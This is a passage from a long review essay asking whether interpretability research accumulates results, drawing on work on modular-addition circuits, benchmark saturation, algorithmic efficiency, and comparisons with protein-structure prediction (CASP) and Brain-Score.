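The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but 2 and 4 each score 0.87, so a little noise could change the result. The network therefore repeats the calculation on other circles, where one hour is a larger turn. The table shows what happens when each hour is a 150-degree turn on a second circle.

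| Possible answer to 8 + 7 | 30° per hour | 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The two waves reinforce each other at 3 and partly cancel elsewhere, so the lead over the best wrong answer grows from 0.13 to 1. For inputs $a$ and $b$, a possible answer $c$ and a modulus $P$, the full score is

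$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \qquad w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{P},$$

where each *frequency* $k$ corresponds to one circle and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

### Watching the mechanism form

This formula explained 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss (the training penalty), while removing any other frequency did not. When Nanda and colleagues removed everything except the five frequencies, the loss fell by 70 percent.

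They also used the explanation to define two measures for detecting the mechanism during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept in its output. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training questions when those five are removed. A network that has only memorised answers should have a high restricted loss and a low excluded loss, and one that adds by rotation should show the reverse.

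For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, it was already building the rotation mechanism. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary loss on test questions hardly moved. Test accuracy jumped only after that, when weight decay, a training rule that favours small weights, removed the memorised answers.

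These *progress measures* therefore detected a change that test accuracy missed. However, researchers have to finish training a network before they know which frequencies to track. Nanda and colleagues also say they can't predict when the jump will come.

### One algorithm or two?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a small change in a network's design seemed to change its algorithm. The identities for adding angles require multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information it takes from each part of the input. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, the network still put numbers on circles, but it averaged the two points instead of adding their angles. They named this method the Pizza and the angle-adding method the Clock.

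On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 7 lies in the direction of 7:30. The midpoint of 12 and 3, which have the same sum, lies in the direction of 1:30, on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The pairs 12 and 6, and 1 and 7, both have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums on the clock are 6 and 8.

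The Pizza account therefore predicts which sums a network will find hard. Its score for one circle is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

and the first factor, which the Clock formula lacks, shrinks to zero as the inputs approach opposite sides. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, this formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the output, compared with 75 percent for the Clock. With one circle the network got 32.8 percent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 percent, because each circle covers for the others' weak spots. As the researchers increased the role of attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock.

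McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods were versions of one, and compared both to the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 are enough to identify an hour on a 12-hour clock. For example, the sum 8 + 7 leaves remainders of 0 and 3, and 3 is the only hour that fits both. A prime modulus such as 59 can't be factored this way, but each circle still narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets.

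From this they derived how many circles a network needs. Suppose it has $m$ circles with random frequencies and equal weights, so that the right answer scores $m$. For a modulus $n$, if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1},$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$. For a 90 percent chance of a lead of one-tenth of $m$, six circles are enough for a modulus of 113, and eight are enough for 1,130. The number should therefore grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and it did in the Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks that McCracken and colleagues trained on a wide range of moduli. One kind of network is an exception. If it has a single hidden layer and no trainable representation of its inputs, it learns every available frequency, and they don't know why.

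That December, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) published *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the signals entering the first layer of neurons formed the same flat disc, which is what averaging two points produces. They found the same pattern in hundreds of newly trained networks and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. If they are right, the original account was right about the circles and the final scores but wrong about how the network combines the two angles.

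That may not end the argument, because the two kinds of network behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues tested them in 2023. They measured how much the score of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs, using a scale from 0 to 1 on which a low value means heavy dependence. Their main Pizza example measured 0.17 and their Clock example 0.85. Whether these are two algorithms or two versions of one depends partly on how much detail a description of an algorithm should include.

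### The dispute over permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, asked whether the rotation mechanism was a special case of something more general. They trained networks on *groups*, which are collections of operations that can be combined. Their main example was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where the network has to find the single rearrangement that gives the same result as two others carried out in turn.

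Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network trained to combine two rearrangements looks up a matrix for each one, multiplies the matrices and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. In modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the mechanism Nanda and colleagues described is one example of this method. Chughtai and colleagues reported the same method for seven groups and showed that the progress measures also worked for rearrangements. The general method therefore seemed to be universal, but networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different families of matrices, called representations, and which ones they learned seemed arbitrary.

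Ten months later, Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. Except in the simplest case, which tracks whether a rearrangement is odd or even, they found no sign that the network multiplied matrices. Instead, its neurons sorted rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as all those that put object 5 in first place. The two inputs to a neuron cancelled out when the combined rearrangement belonged to that neuron's set, and together the neurons identified the answer.

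Most of the earlier evidence was consistent with both accounts, so Stander and colleagues tested predictions that followed only from theirs. Neurons in these networks discard negative signals. If a neuron detects whether its inputs cancel, it should work even better when negative signals are replaced with positive ones of the same size. With this change, the networks stayed perfectly accurate and their loss fell.

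Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both earlier groups had described individual neurons correctly but had missed how they work together. In their account, the matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves, which produces the patterns both groups had seen. This also explains why networks in the first study learned one representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the more common representation and 100 for the other.

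Wu and colleagues also found a way to test an explanation without already knowing the right one. It relies on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove that it is accurate with less work than trying every input. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran the programs on 100 networks trained on rearrangements of five objects. With the coset account, the guaranteed minimum was never above 0 percent. With the new account, it was at least 95 percent for 45 of the networks, and calculating it took about a third of the time needed to try every input.

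But for roughly half the networks, the new account also yielded no guarantee. Wu and colleagues examined these networks and found that many did depart from the new account, so the test had exposed real gaps. The test is less reliable for rejecting an explanation, because a poor guarantee can also result from a clumsy translation of the explanation into a program. The experiments that had supported the coset account were weaker evidence than they seemed. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset mechanism, the results also seemed to support the coset account.

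### Why a neuron gets its frequency

None of these papers fully explained how training produces the circles. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces training from the random initial weights of a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies. The frequency that starts strongest, and whose input and output waves are best aligned, grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left. In principle, researchers can therefore predict a neuron's final frequency before training begins. Chughtai and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that this might be possible.

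He and colleagues also explain how unreliable neurons produce a reliable answer. The neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around its circle, so their errors cancel, much as in a majority vote. The same account splits the period after memorisation into two stages, refining the timeline from 2023. Much of the theory uses neurons that square their input, which simplifies the mathematics. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) includes a proof for the more usual kind of neuron. If each neuron has one frequency and random phases chosen in the right relation to each other, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the network gets wider.

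### Did the explanations accumulate?

This research has no rising scores, because nearly all the networks already answer perfectly and nobody ranks the explanations. Wu and colleagues' guarantees are the closest thing to a benchmark. The standard of additive gains doesn't strictly apply either, but it requires results to survive re-testing, and the main result has survived it. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) cites seven studies that found circles in networks trained on modular addition, and *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found similar wave patterns in networks that read their inputs one at a time.

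However, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers in Zhong and colleagues' study met their criterion for circles, and at most 12 percent of the deeper ones did. The criterion was strict, and McCracken and colleagues later found simple waves under a wide range of training conditions. But some of the 2023 networks arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves that nobody had explained.

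The case that explanations accumulated is much stronger. Later researchers reused earlier networks and measurements, corrected specific claims, and predicted things their predecessors could not, such as which sums are hard, how many circles a network needs and which frequency a neuron will learn. This is a clear exception to the claim that interpretability research mostly overturns earlier findings without extending them. Researchers didn't need scores to make this progress, but they probably did need a common object of study. Because Stander and colleagues used the same task and network design as Chughtai and colleagues, neither side could blame their disagreement on different data.

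Corrections were still slow, even though the networks fit easily on one computer. More than two and a half years passed between the first account of the Clock and the claim that it doesn't occur in practice.

### From clock faces to language models

Critics can fairly object that researchers chose an unusually convenient problem. Stander and colleagues say they had the advantages of a small network, access to every possible input and a well-developed branch of mathematics that suits the task. Researchers studying a language model would have none of these advantages. Even with them, two careful teams disagreed about what the network was doing. Nanda and colleagues also say that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

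*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that many modular operations other than addition are difficult to analyze exactly. It proposes two new progress measures, one that works well for addition and one that works well for multiplication. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks learn every group through exact or approximate cosets, but their evidence comes from two extremes, modular addition and permutations.

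The best reply to these objections is that language models also seem to represent numbers on circles. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a model's representation of a number as a generalised helix. One direction tracks the number's size, while circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 track its position within each cycle. On the circle with period 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point.

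*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a related finding by Feucht and colleagues. Llama 3.1 uses the same circles for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. None has a period of 12 for months or 7 for weekdays, which is what someone relying on the small networks alone would have looked for. The general idea of adding on several circles carried over, but researchers had to study the language model itself to find out which circles it uses.

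These circles might also help explain the low scores for the carried 1 in the public contest on locating mechanisms, since a model that adds on circles may not need to carry. This is speculation, but researchers could test it by scoring the hypothesis that the model uses positions on the circles instead of a carried digit.

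## Which comparisons between fields are fair

Image classifiers made fewer errors nearly every year, while researchers who studied modular addition corrected and extended one another's explanations. Both kinds of research are cumulative, but in different senses, so comparing them directly wouldn't show which field works better. The two cases also differ in the age of their tests, the number of competitors and how researchers can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

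| Case | Shared test since | Entrants | Ground truth | External criterion | What counts as a result | Sense of "cumulative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification (ImageNet) | 2010 | 172 entries in 2016 | Human labels | Practical image tasks | Lower error | Rising scores, some additive gains |
| Machine translation (WMT) | 2006 | About 19 systems per language pair rated in 2025 | No single right answer | Human ratings | Better translations | Better systems, additive gains unclear |
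| Document retrieval (TREC, MS MARCO) | Early 1990s | 109 papers on one collection | Relevance judgements | Fuller judgements, for MS MARCO | Better ranking | Little for years, then rising scores |
| Recommendation | No common test | No contest in the audits | Users' real choices | None in the audits | Better ranking | Very little |
| Metric learning | Shared data only | No contest | Class labels | None in the audit | Better image search | Very little |
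| Saliency maps (ROAR) | 2018 | No contest | Only for artificial data | None for real networks | Larger fall in accuracy | Very little |
| Sparse autoencoders (SAEBench, AxBench) | 2025 | No contest | Concept labels | Artificial model with known features | Better detection or steering | Rising scores, explanation disputed |
| Circuits (MIB) | 2025 | Four teams | None in ordinary models | One network with a known circuit | Closer match to the model's output | One rising score, modest additive gains |
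| Planted behaviours (AuditBench, Pando) | 2026 | No contest | The planted behaviour | Behaviours models already have | Correct guess or prediction | Too early to tell |
| Modular addition | None | Several groups | None in advance | Proofs of minimum accuracy | Account of a mechanism | Accumulated explanation |

ImageNet and WMT have older tests, more competitors and better ways to check a result than the interpretability cases, so nobody can credit their progress to the shared test alone. Having a shared test also doesn't reliably predict whether a field's work accumulates. Metric learning had public data and known answers but accumulated very little, while research on modular addition accumulated explanations without a shared test.

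### Famous benchmarks are unusual

People who treat benchmark fields as a model usually have ImageNet in mind, but few benchmarks have had a history like ImageNet's. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) covers 3,765 vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public archive of results. Only 51 percent of them had results from three or more points in time.

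For 654 benchmarks, the archive had at least five successive record scores over at least a year, the minimum for drawing a curve. Some benchmarks use several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves, which an algorithm sorted by shape. Of these, 460 showed steady growth (Ott and colleagues give ImageNet as an example), 378 levelled off early, and 241 stayed almost flat for a long time before a sudden jump. At most 460 of the 3,765 benchmarks, or 12 percent, therefore have a record of steady growth.

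Dataset use was also uneven. Among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22 percent appeared in as many papers as all the others combined.

A flat curve doesn't always mean failure, because researchers may have solved the task or lost interest in it. Poorly tuned baselines, the main problem in recommendation and metric learning, don't show up in the shape of a curve, so a rising curve doesn't prove success.

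Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at 60 language model benchmarks, most of them widely used, and found that 29 could no longer separate the best models well. To measure saturation, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get $R$, then calculated $e^{-R^2}$, counting a result of 0.7 or more as high saturation.

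The number 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues counted test questions. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treated a test of $n$ questions as if it had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 90 percent on 10,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 88, the saturation score is about 0.8 when the test is treated as having 100 questions, but practically zero when all 10,000 are counted. When they counted every question in their own data, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order but only 18 percent remained in the same saturation category, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the count.

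The choice of examples affects the interpretability side of the comparison too. Critics tend to cite saliency maps and sparse autoencoders, which disappointed many people. A defender who answers with modular addition is also being selective, because that case is favourable to interpretability.

### Scores that rise with computing power

One way to separate the effect of new ideas from that of computing power is to measure how much less computation a new training method needs to match an old one's results. By a 2024 estimate, better methods made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the computation used for training grew by a factor of about ten million.

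In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by testing individual innovations on small models. Most of the innovations reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The experiment also directly tested whether the gains were additive, which for efficiency gains means that they multiply. Multiplying the separate gains predicts a 21.7-fold reduction, but all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold reduction, little more than a third of the prediction.

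Two changes mattered far more at large scale. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers. The other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the computing budgets of 2023:

| Change | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
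| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, the share due to the first two changes is a ratio of logarithms, $\ln(352 \times 3.7)/\ln(3{,}360)$, or 88 percent.

The transformer's advantage also grew with scale. An LSTM needed about eight times as much computation as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. A field whose budgets grow every year can therefore record yearly efficiency gains from an idea from 2017. The choice of baseline can also create or remove the trend. In one calculation, a series of increasingly large models improves by 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs but does not improve compared with ordinary transformers.

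These are long extrapolations, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small innovations might explain the gap. The two large changes still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied their main assumption, the difference in how the two kinds of network scale, by 25 percent.

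Computing power doesn't explain all the progress, though. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training a network to AlexNet's level on ImageNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. This reduction is a better measure of new ideas in image classification than the accuracy curve.

Larger budgets let interpretability researchers run more experiments, but they also make the work harder because the models to be explained grow. In the study of active neurons, a single prediction by the largest Gemma 3 model involved about 20 times as many neurons as one by the smallest.

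### Age and size

In comparisons of this kind, it is easy to mistake a difference in age for a difference in quality. In Akhtar and colleagues' sample, multilingual benchmarks seemed to stay useful longer than English-only ones largely because they were newer, with an average age of 33 months compared with 49.

MIB, the benchmark for finding circuits, held its first contest in 2025, so the fair comparison is with ImageNet's first year, 2010. ImageNet had 35 entries that year, and MIB had ten methods from four teams. Interpretability still looks small, but not as small as it does next to ImageNet's 172 entries in 2016.

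Interpretability research is also growing quickly. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) counted papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading natural language processing conferences. The number rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth among the subject areas they compared.

Interpretability's youth explains its lack of mature tests better than its lack of lasting results. In 2013, a year after AlexNet, researchers were already visualising the internals of large image classifiers, so interpretability has had about as long to accumulate results as deep learning for images.

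### Methods, findings and changing models

Researchers can rank image classification methods by testing them on the same photographs, but a finding such as "this part of GPT-2 copies names" can't be ranked that way and may be true only of GPT-2. ImageNet's photographs stayed the same while the models changed, whereas interpretability researchers study the models themselves, which developers replace every few months.

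We don't yet know how far findings about one model apply to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) points out that two models can share a mechanism in several ways. The parts might do the same job, sit in the same place, appear at the same stage of training, connect to other parts in the same way, or have similar weights.

Trott tested two of these on a simple component, an attention head that looks at the token just before the current one. He used four sizes of the open model Pythia, with nine copies of each that differed in their random starting weights. In nearly all of them, such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their position in the network varied much more. So a claim about when the component forms would hold for another copy, but a claim about where it is might not. Trott measured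 only what the heads attend to, which doesn't prove what they do.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that different models' internal activity is very similar before they settle on an answer (0.875 on a scale where 1 is identical) and much less similar afterwards (0.274). Findings about how models process their input should therefore apply across models, but findings about late stages of reasoning probably won't. This inference rests on similarity scores rather than tests of particular findings.

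Tools have a better chance of carrying over between models. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) moved tools between 110 pairs of language models by learning a mathematical map from one model's activity to the other's. One tool, which detected whether a review was positive, was right 89.5 percent of the time when built directly in the second model. When the tool was moved from another model, its accuracy was 81.7 percent if the map was learned from ordinary questions and 89.6 percent if the researchers added unlabelled reviews. With a map learned only from school mathematics problems, accuracy fell to 57.5 percent, not far above guessing.

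Evidence is more limited for networks other than transformers. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers have adapted some techniques to these networks "with varying success".

Comparing interpretability methods with methods from other fields can be fair if all the methods are applied to the same models. But it is unfair to compare a method's score with a finding about one model, because the finding was not proposed as a competing method.

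### Benchmark gains that came from interpretability

The fields aren't independent either. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), AxBench co-author Christopher Potts argues that interpretability has already improved models and that critics overlook this. He lists several examples, and the original papers for two of them show how much interpretability contributed.

The oldest example is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which visualised what the first two layers of AlexNet responded to. The first layer picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between. The second showed distortions because the first layer's filters moved across the image in steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 pixels across to 7 and the steps from four to two. A single network's top-5 error on ImageNet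 fell from 18.2 to 16.5 percent.

Zeiler and Fergus's lowest error was 14.8 percent, from a combination of six networks, but one of those had larger middle layers, which the visualisations had not suggested. Five networks with only the changes to filters and steps reached 15.3 percent, compared with 16.4 for five copies of AlexNet. Interpretability therefore lowered the error by one to two points, in a contest where the winning error fell by almost ten points over the next two years. They didn't compare their approach with a plain search over filter sizes, which might have found the same settings.

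Potts's more recent example starts with *induction heads*, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Interpretability researchers had argued that this ability accounts for much of how transformers learn from examples in a prompt. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tasks based on this idea to find out why state space models, an alternative to transformers, were worse at language. In one, a model has to recall what followed a special marker. In the other, it sees a list of paired symbols and has to give the partner of one of them.

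| Model | Marker task (%) | Pairs task (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 (new design) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. The older designs failed the small tasks, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to pass them. H3 almost closed the perplexity gap on real text.

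A hybrid of H3 and two ordinary attention layers beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6. But Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored 19.8, so most of the hybrid's success didn't depend on the new design. The improvement from 24.0 to 21.0 without attention is much better evidence for Potts's claim.

The pairs task has since become a benchmark itself. According to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025), researchers adopted it because judging new designs with it takes little compute, and *MDN* (2026) still uses a version of it. Fu and colleagues cite separate work for the task, so the research on induction heads was probably the reason to care about the task, not its source.

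Both examples are sound, but a list of successes can't show how often interpretability helps. Potts also counts informal analysis of how networks behave as interpretability. By that definition, nearly every improvement to a neural network came partly from interpretability, which makes the claim hard to test. He concedes he has no comparable success story for AI safety.

Mosbach and colleagues built a citation network of 185,384 papers around the two conferences and surveyed 138 people who work on language processing. Most citations of interpretability papers came from outside the subfield. Among 456 outside papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers, over a third proposed new methods.

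The most successful papers outside interpretability depended on it less. Of the 50 most cited, 28 were not strongly influenced by any interpretability work. Researchers cited leading interpretability papers mainly as background and other leading papers mainly for their methods. Most survey respondents thought progress since 2019 would have been slower without interpretability, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did. When asked what the subfield lacked, a quarter of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding or a bigger picture.

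The study defines interpretability broadly, including work on models' limitations and robustness. It relied on an automatic system to decide which citations were influential, and its conference papers end in 2023. The study still supports a modest version of Potts's argument, that interpretability contributes to progress in benchmark fields but doesn't drive it. If so, interpretability deserves credit for some of those fields' gains, and a comparison that treats the two as rivals credits all of them to the benchmark fields.

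### A model from physics and psychology

Hedges faced a similar problem in 1987, when many people assumed that results in physics were far more consistent than those in psychology. He chose one question that made sense in both fields, whether repeated studies of the same quantity agree as well as their stated errors imply. For $k$ studies with results $T_i$, standard errors $S_i$ and weighted average $\bar{T}$, he calculated

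$$R = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(\frac{T_i-\bar{T}}{S_i}\right)^2,$$

a statistic that physicists had used since the 1930s. It should be about 1 if the studies differ only by chance. If three laboratories report 10, 12 and 14, each with a standard error of 1, then $R$ is $(4+0+4)/2 = 4$, so they disagree more than they should.

For physics, Hedges used 13 sets of results, one for every mass or lifetime of a stable particle that at least ten studies had measured. For psychology and education, he used 13 sets on subjects such as sex differences in spatial ability and the effects of school desegregation. The average $R$ was 2.11 in physics and 2.09 in psychology, and in each field the results within six of the 13 sets disagreed by more than chance would explain. Physicists' published averages looked more consistent, with an $R$ of 1.43, but the reviewers who compiled them had left out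 about a third of the studies.

Hedges chose the physics cases by a fixed rule, but he chose the psychology cases partly for their available data and rigorous reviews, so the match wasn't perfect. Larger standard errors also lower $R$, which makes cautious laboratories seem to agree more closely. If the three laboratories had reported standard errors of 2, $R$ would be 1 and they would seem to agree perfectly. Hedges accepted that psychology might still be worse at building theories, which his comparison didn't measure.

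Bailey (2017) reached a similar result in a much larger study, *Not Normal*, which analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. The study found that medical researchers generally judge their uncertainties as well as physicists do, but that uncertainty shrinks faster in physics. Two fields can therefore be equally consistent while one progresses faster.

### Comparisons that pass and comparisons that fail

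Comparing circuit-finding methods with metric learning comes close to Hedges's standard, because both fields rank methods on fixed data and can test fairly whether newer methods still beat older ones. In metric learning, 13 years of new loss functions improved results by at most about four points. In circuit finding, integrated gradients beat the older attribution patching on one of MIB's two scores for every combination of task and model, but its advantage on the other score disappeared on new tasks. By this measure, interpretability doesn't look less cumulative than metric learning. The main weakness of the comparison is that finding an image of the right class is close to what users of metric learning want, whereas MIB's scores are more distant proxies for understanding.

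Comparing sparse autoencoders with neural recommenders is also fair, because researchers tested both against simpler tools that do the same job. The simpler tools usually performed better in both fields. Outside critics carried out the recommendation audits, while some of the evidence against sparse autoencoders came from people who had worked on them, so interpretability researchers may have corrected their own field more readily in this case.

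Explanations in one field should be compared with explanations in the other. Image classification researchers still disagree about why their model rankings held up, whereas interpretability researchers studying modular addition found tests that distinguished between some of their competing explanations. The comparison is still uneven, because the modular addition researchers had a much easier object to study.

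Comparing ImageNet's accuracy curve with a list of interpretability findings is unfair in nearly every respect. The curve comes from one of the most successful benchmarks, and part of its rise is due to faster computers. It shows rising scores, while critics of the findings complain that explanations don't accumulate. The findings also concern different models, so they would not form a curve even if all of them were correct.

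The same method can produce the opposite verdict, that interpretability is the cumulative field, if the only cases compared are steering and neural recommendation. Steering scores on AxBench rose substantially within two years, while 11 of 12 neural recommenders did worse than simple baselines.

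## Whether an explanatory science should be judged by benchmarks

A team that lowered its error on ImageNet had achieved its goal, which was a program that labels photographs correctly. Interpretability researchers want to explain networks, so a better score is at most a sign that they have succeeded. Structural biologists and vision neuroscientists were in a similar position when they adopted shared tests, and both groups have since argued about what the scores prove.

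### Predicting protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Since 1994, structural biologists have run a contest to predict these shapes, called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years, the organisers collect proteins with unpublished structures that laboratories have just worked out or soon will, and give contestants only the amino-acid sequences. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing who made each prediction. Contestants can't tune a program to answers that aren't public, so CASP avoids the test-set reuse that worried ImageNet researchers.

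The main score, GDT, depends on how many amino acids a prediction puts in nearly the right place. The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as they can. If $P_d$ is the percentage of amino acids within $d$ ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), then

$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}.$$

A prediction scores 81 if 55 percent of its amino acids are within one ångström, 80 percent within two, 92 percent within four and 97 percent within eight. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

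On the hardest proteins, those with no known structure to copy from, the best group's typical score was around 40 or lower for the decade to 2016. AlphaFold, a neural network from the AI company DeepMind, scored just under 60 in 2018. A redesigned version scored 87 in 2020, and its median score across all proteins was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that this version had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method.

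Some commentators announced that AlphaFold had solved protein folding. Four structural biologists, Moore, Hendrickson, Henderson and Brunger, replied in a 2022 letter to *Science* titled "The protein-folding problem: Not yet solved". The dispute is partly about words, because biologists use "the folding problem" for several questions: which forces make a sequence favour one shape, how a chain finds that shape so quickly among an astronomical number of alternatives, and how to predict the shape, which is the only one CASP scores.

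AlphaFold can also predict a protein's shape without following the chain as it folds. It compares the protein with its evolutionary relatives, because pairs of positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), Outeiral, Nissley and Deane tested whether such programs had learned the folding process anyway, by comparing the intermediate steps of AlphaFold and seven other programs with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The steps contained some information about the real pathways, but predicted them less well than a trivial rule based on features such as chain length.

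In *State-of-the-art estimation of protein model accuracy using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) found evidence that AlphaFold had learned some physics. They gave it candidate structures without the evolutionary data, and its confidence was a very good guide to their accuracy. They concluded that it had learned something like an energy function, which gives realistic shapes a low energy and unrealistic ones a high energy. Both results can be right, since a program can recognise a well-folded protein without having learned how the protein folds.

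CASP is encouraging for people who want benchmarks in interpretability, because it made a real advance impossible to dispute and the predictions then helped with explanatory work. In 2022, for example, biologists used AlphaFold's predicted structures to build a far more complete model of the nuclear pore, the gateway into a cell's nucleus. But CASP's assessors have X-ray and microscope measurements of every protein they score, while interpretability researchers have no instrument that independently measures a network's mechanism. A program can also win CASP without explaining folding, just as an entrant could use purely statistical signals to win the mathematics contest to predict which answers survive.

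### Predicting a monkey's neurons

Vision neuroscientists want to know how the brain recognises objects. In *Brain-Score* (2018), Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues proposed ranking neural networks as models of the brain by how well they predict its responses.

The recordings came from macaque monkeys that looked at pictures of objects while electrodes measured neurons in V4 and IT, two areas of the visual system. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a weighted sum of a network's internal activity to the neuron's responses to 90 percent of the pictures, then used it to predict the responses to the other 10 percent. Neurons are noisy, so the researchers divided the correlation between predicted and real responses by the highest correlation the noise allowed. If a network reaches 0.48 and the ceiling is 0.80, it scores 0.60 for that neuron. Alongside the V4 and IT scores, a third component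 measured how closely a network's pattern of mistakes resembled people's. DenseNet-169, the top network in 2018, scored 0.663 for V4, 0.606 for IT and 0.378 for behaviour, which average to 0.549.

Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet also tended to score better as models of the brain, but the relationship weakened above about 70 percent top-1 accuracy. This was useful because it suggested that better classifiers would not automatically be better brain models.

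Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) object in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that high scores of this kind do not test any hypothesis about how vision works. Suppose a neuron responds to round outlines, and most of the round things in the pictures are smooth fruit. A network that ignores outlines and detects smooth skin will predict the neuron's responses well. Adding more pictures of the same kind won't reveal the mistake. An experimenter would have to separate the two features, for instance with a ball of wool and a smooth square tile.

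Psychologists often run experiments like this, and Bowers and colleagues argue that in many of them the networks with good scores don't match the human results. In one well-known case, people who see a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant usually say "cat", while standard networks trained on ImageNet usually classify it as an elephant.

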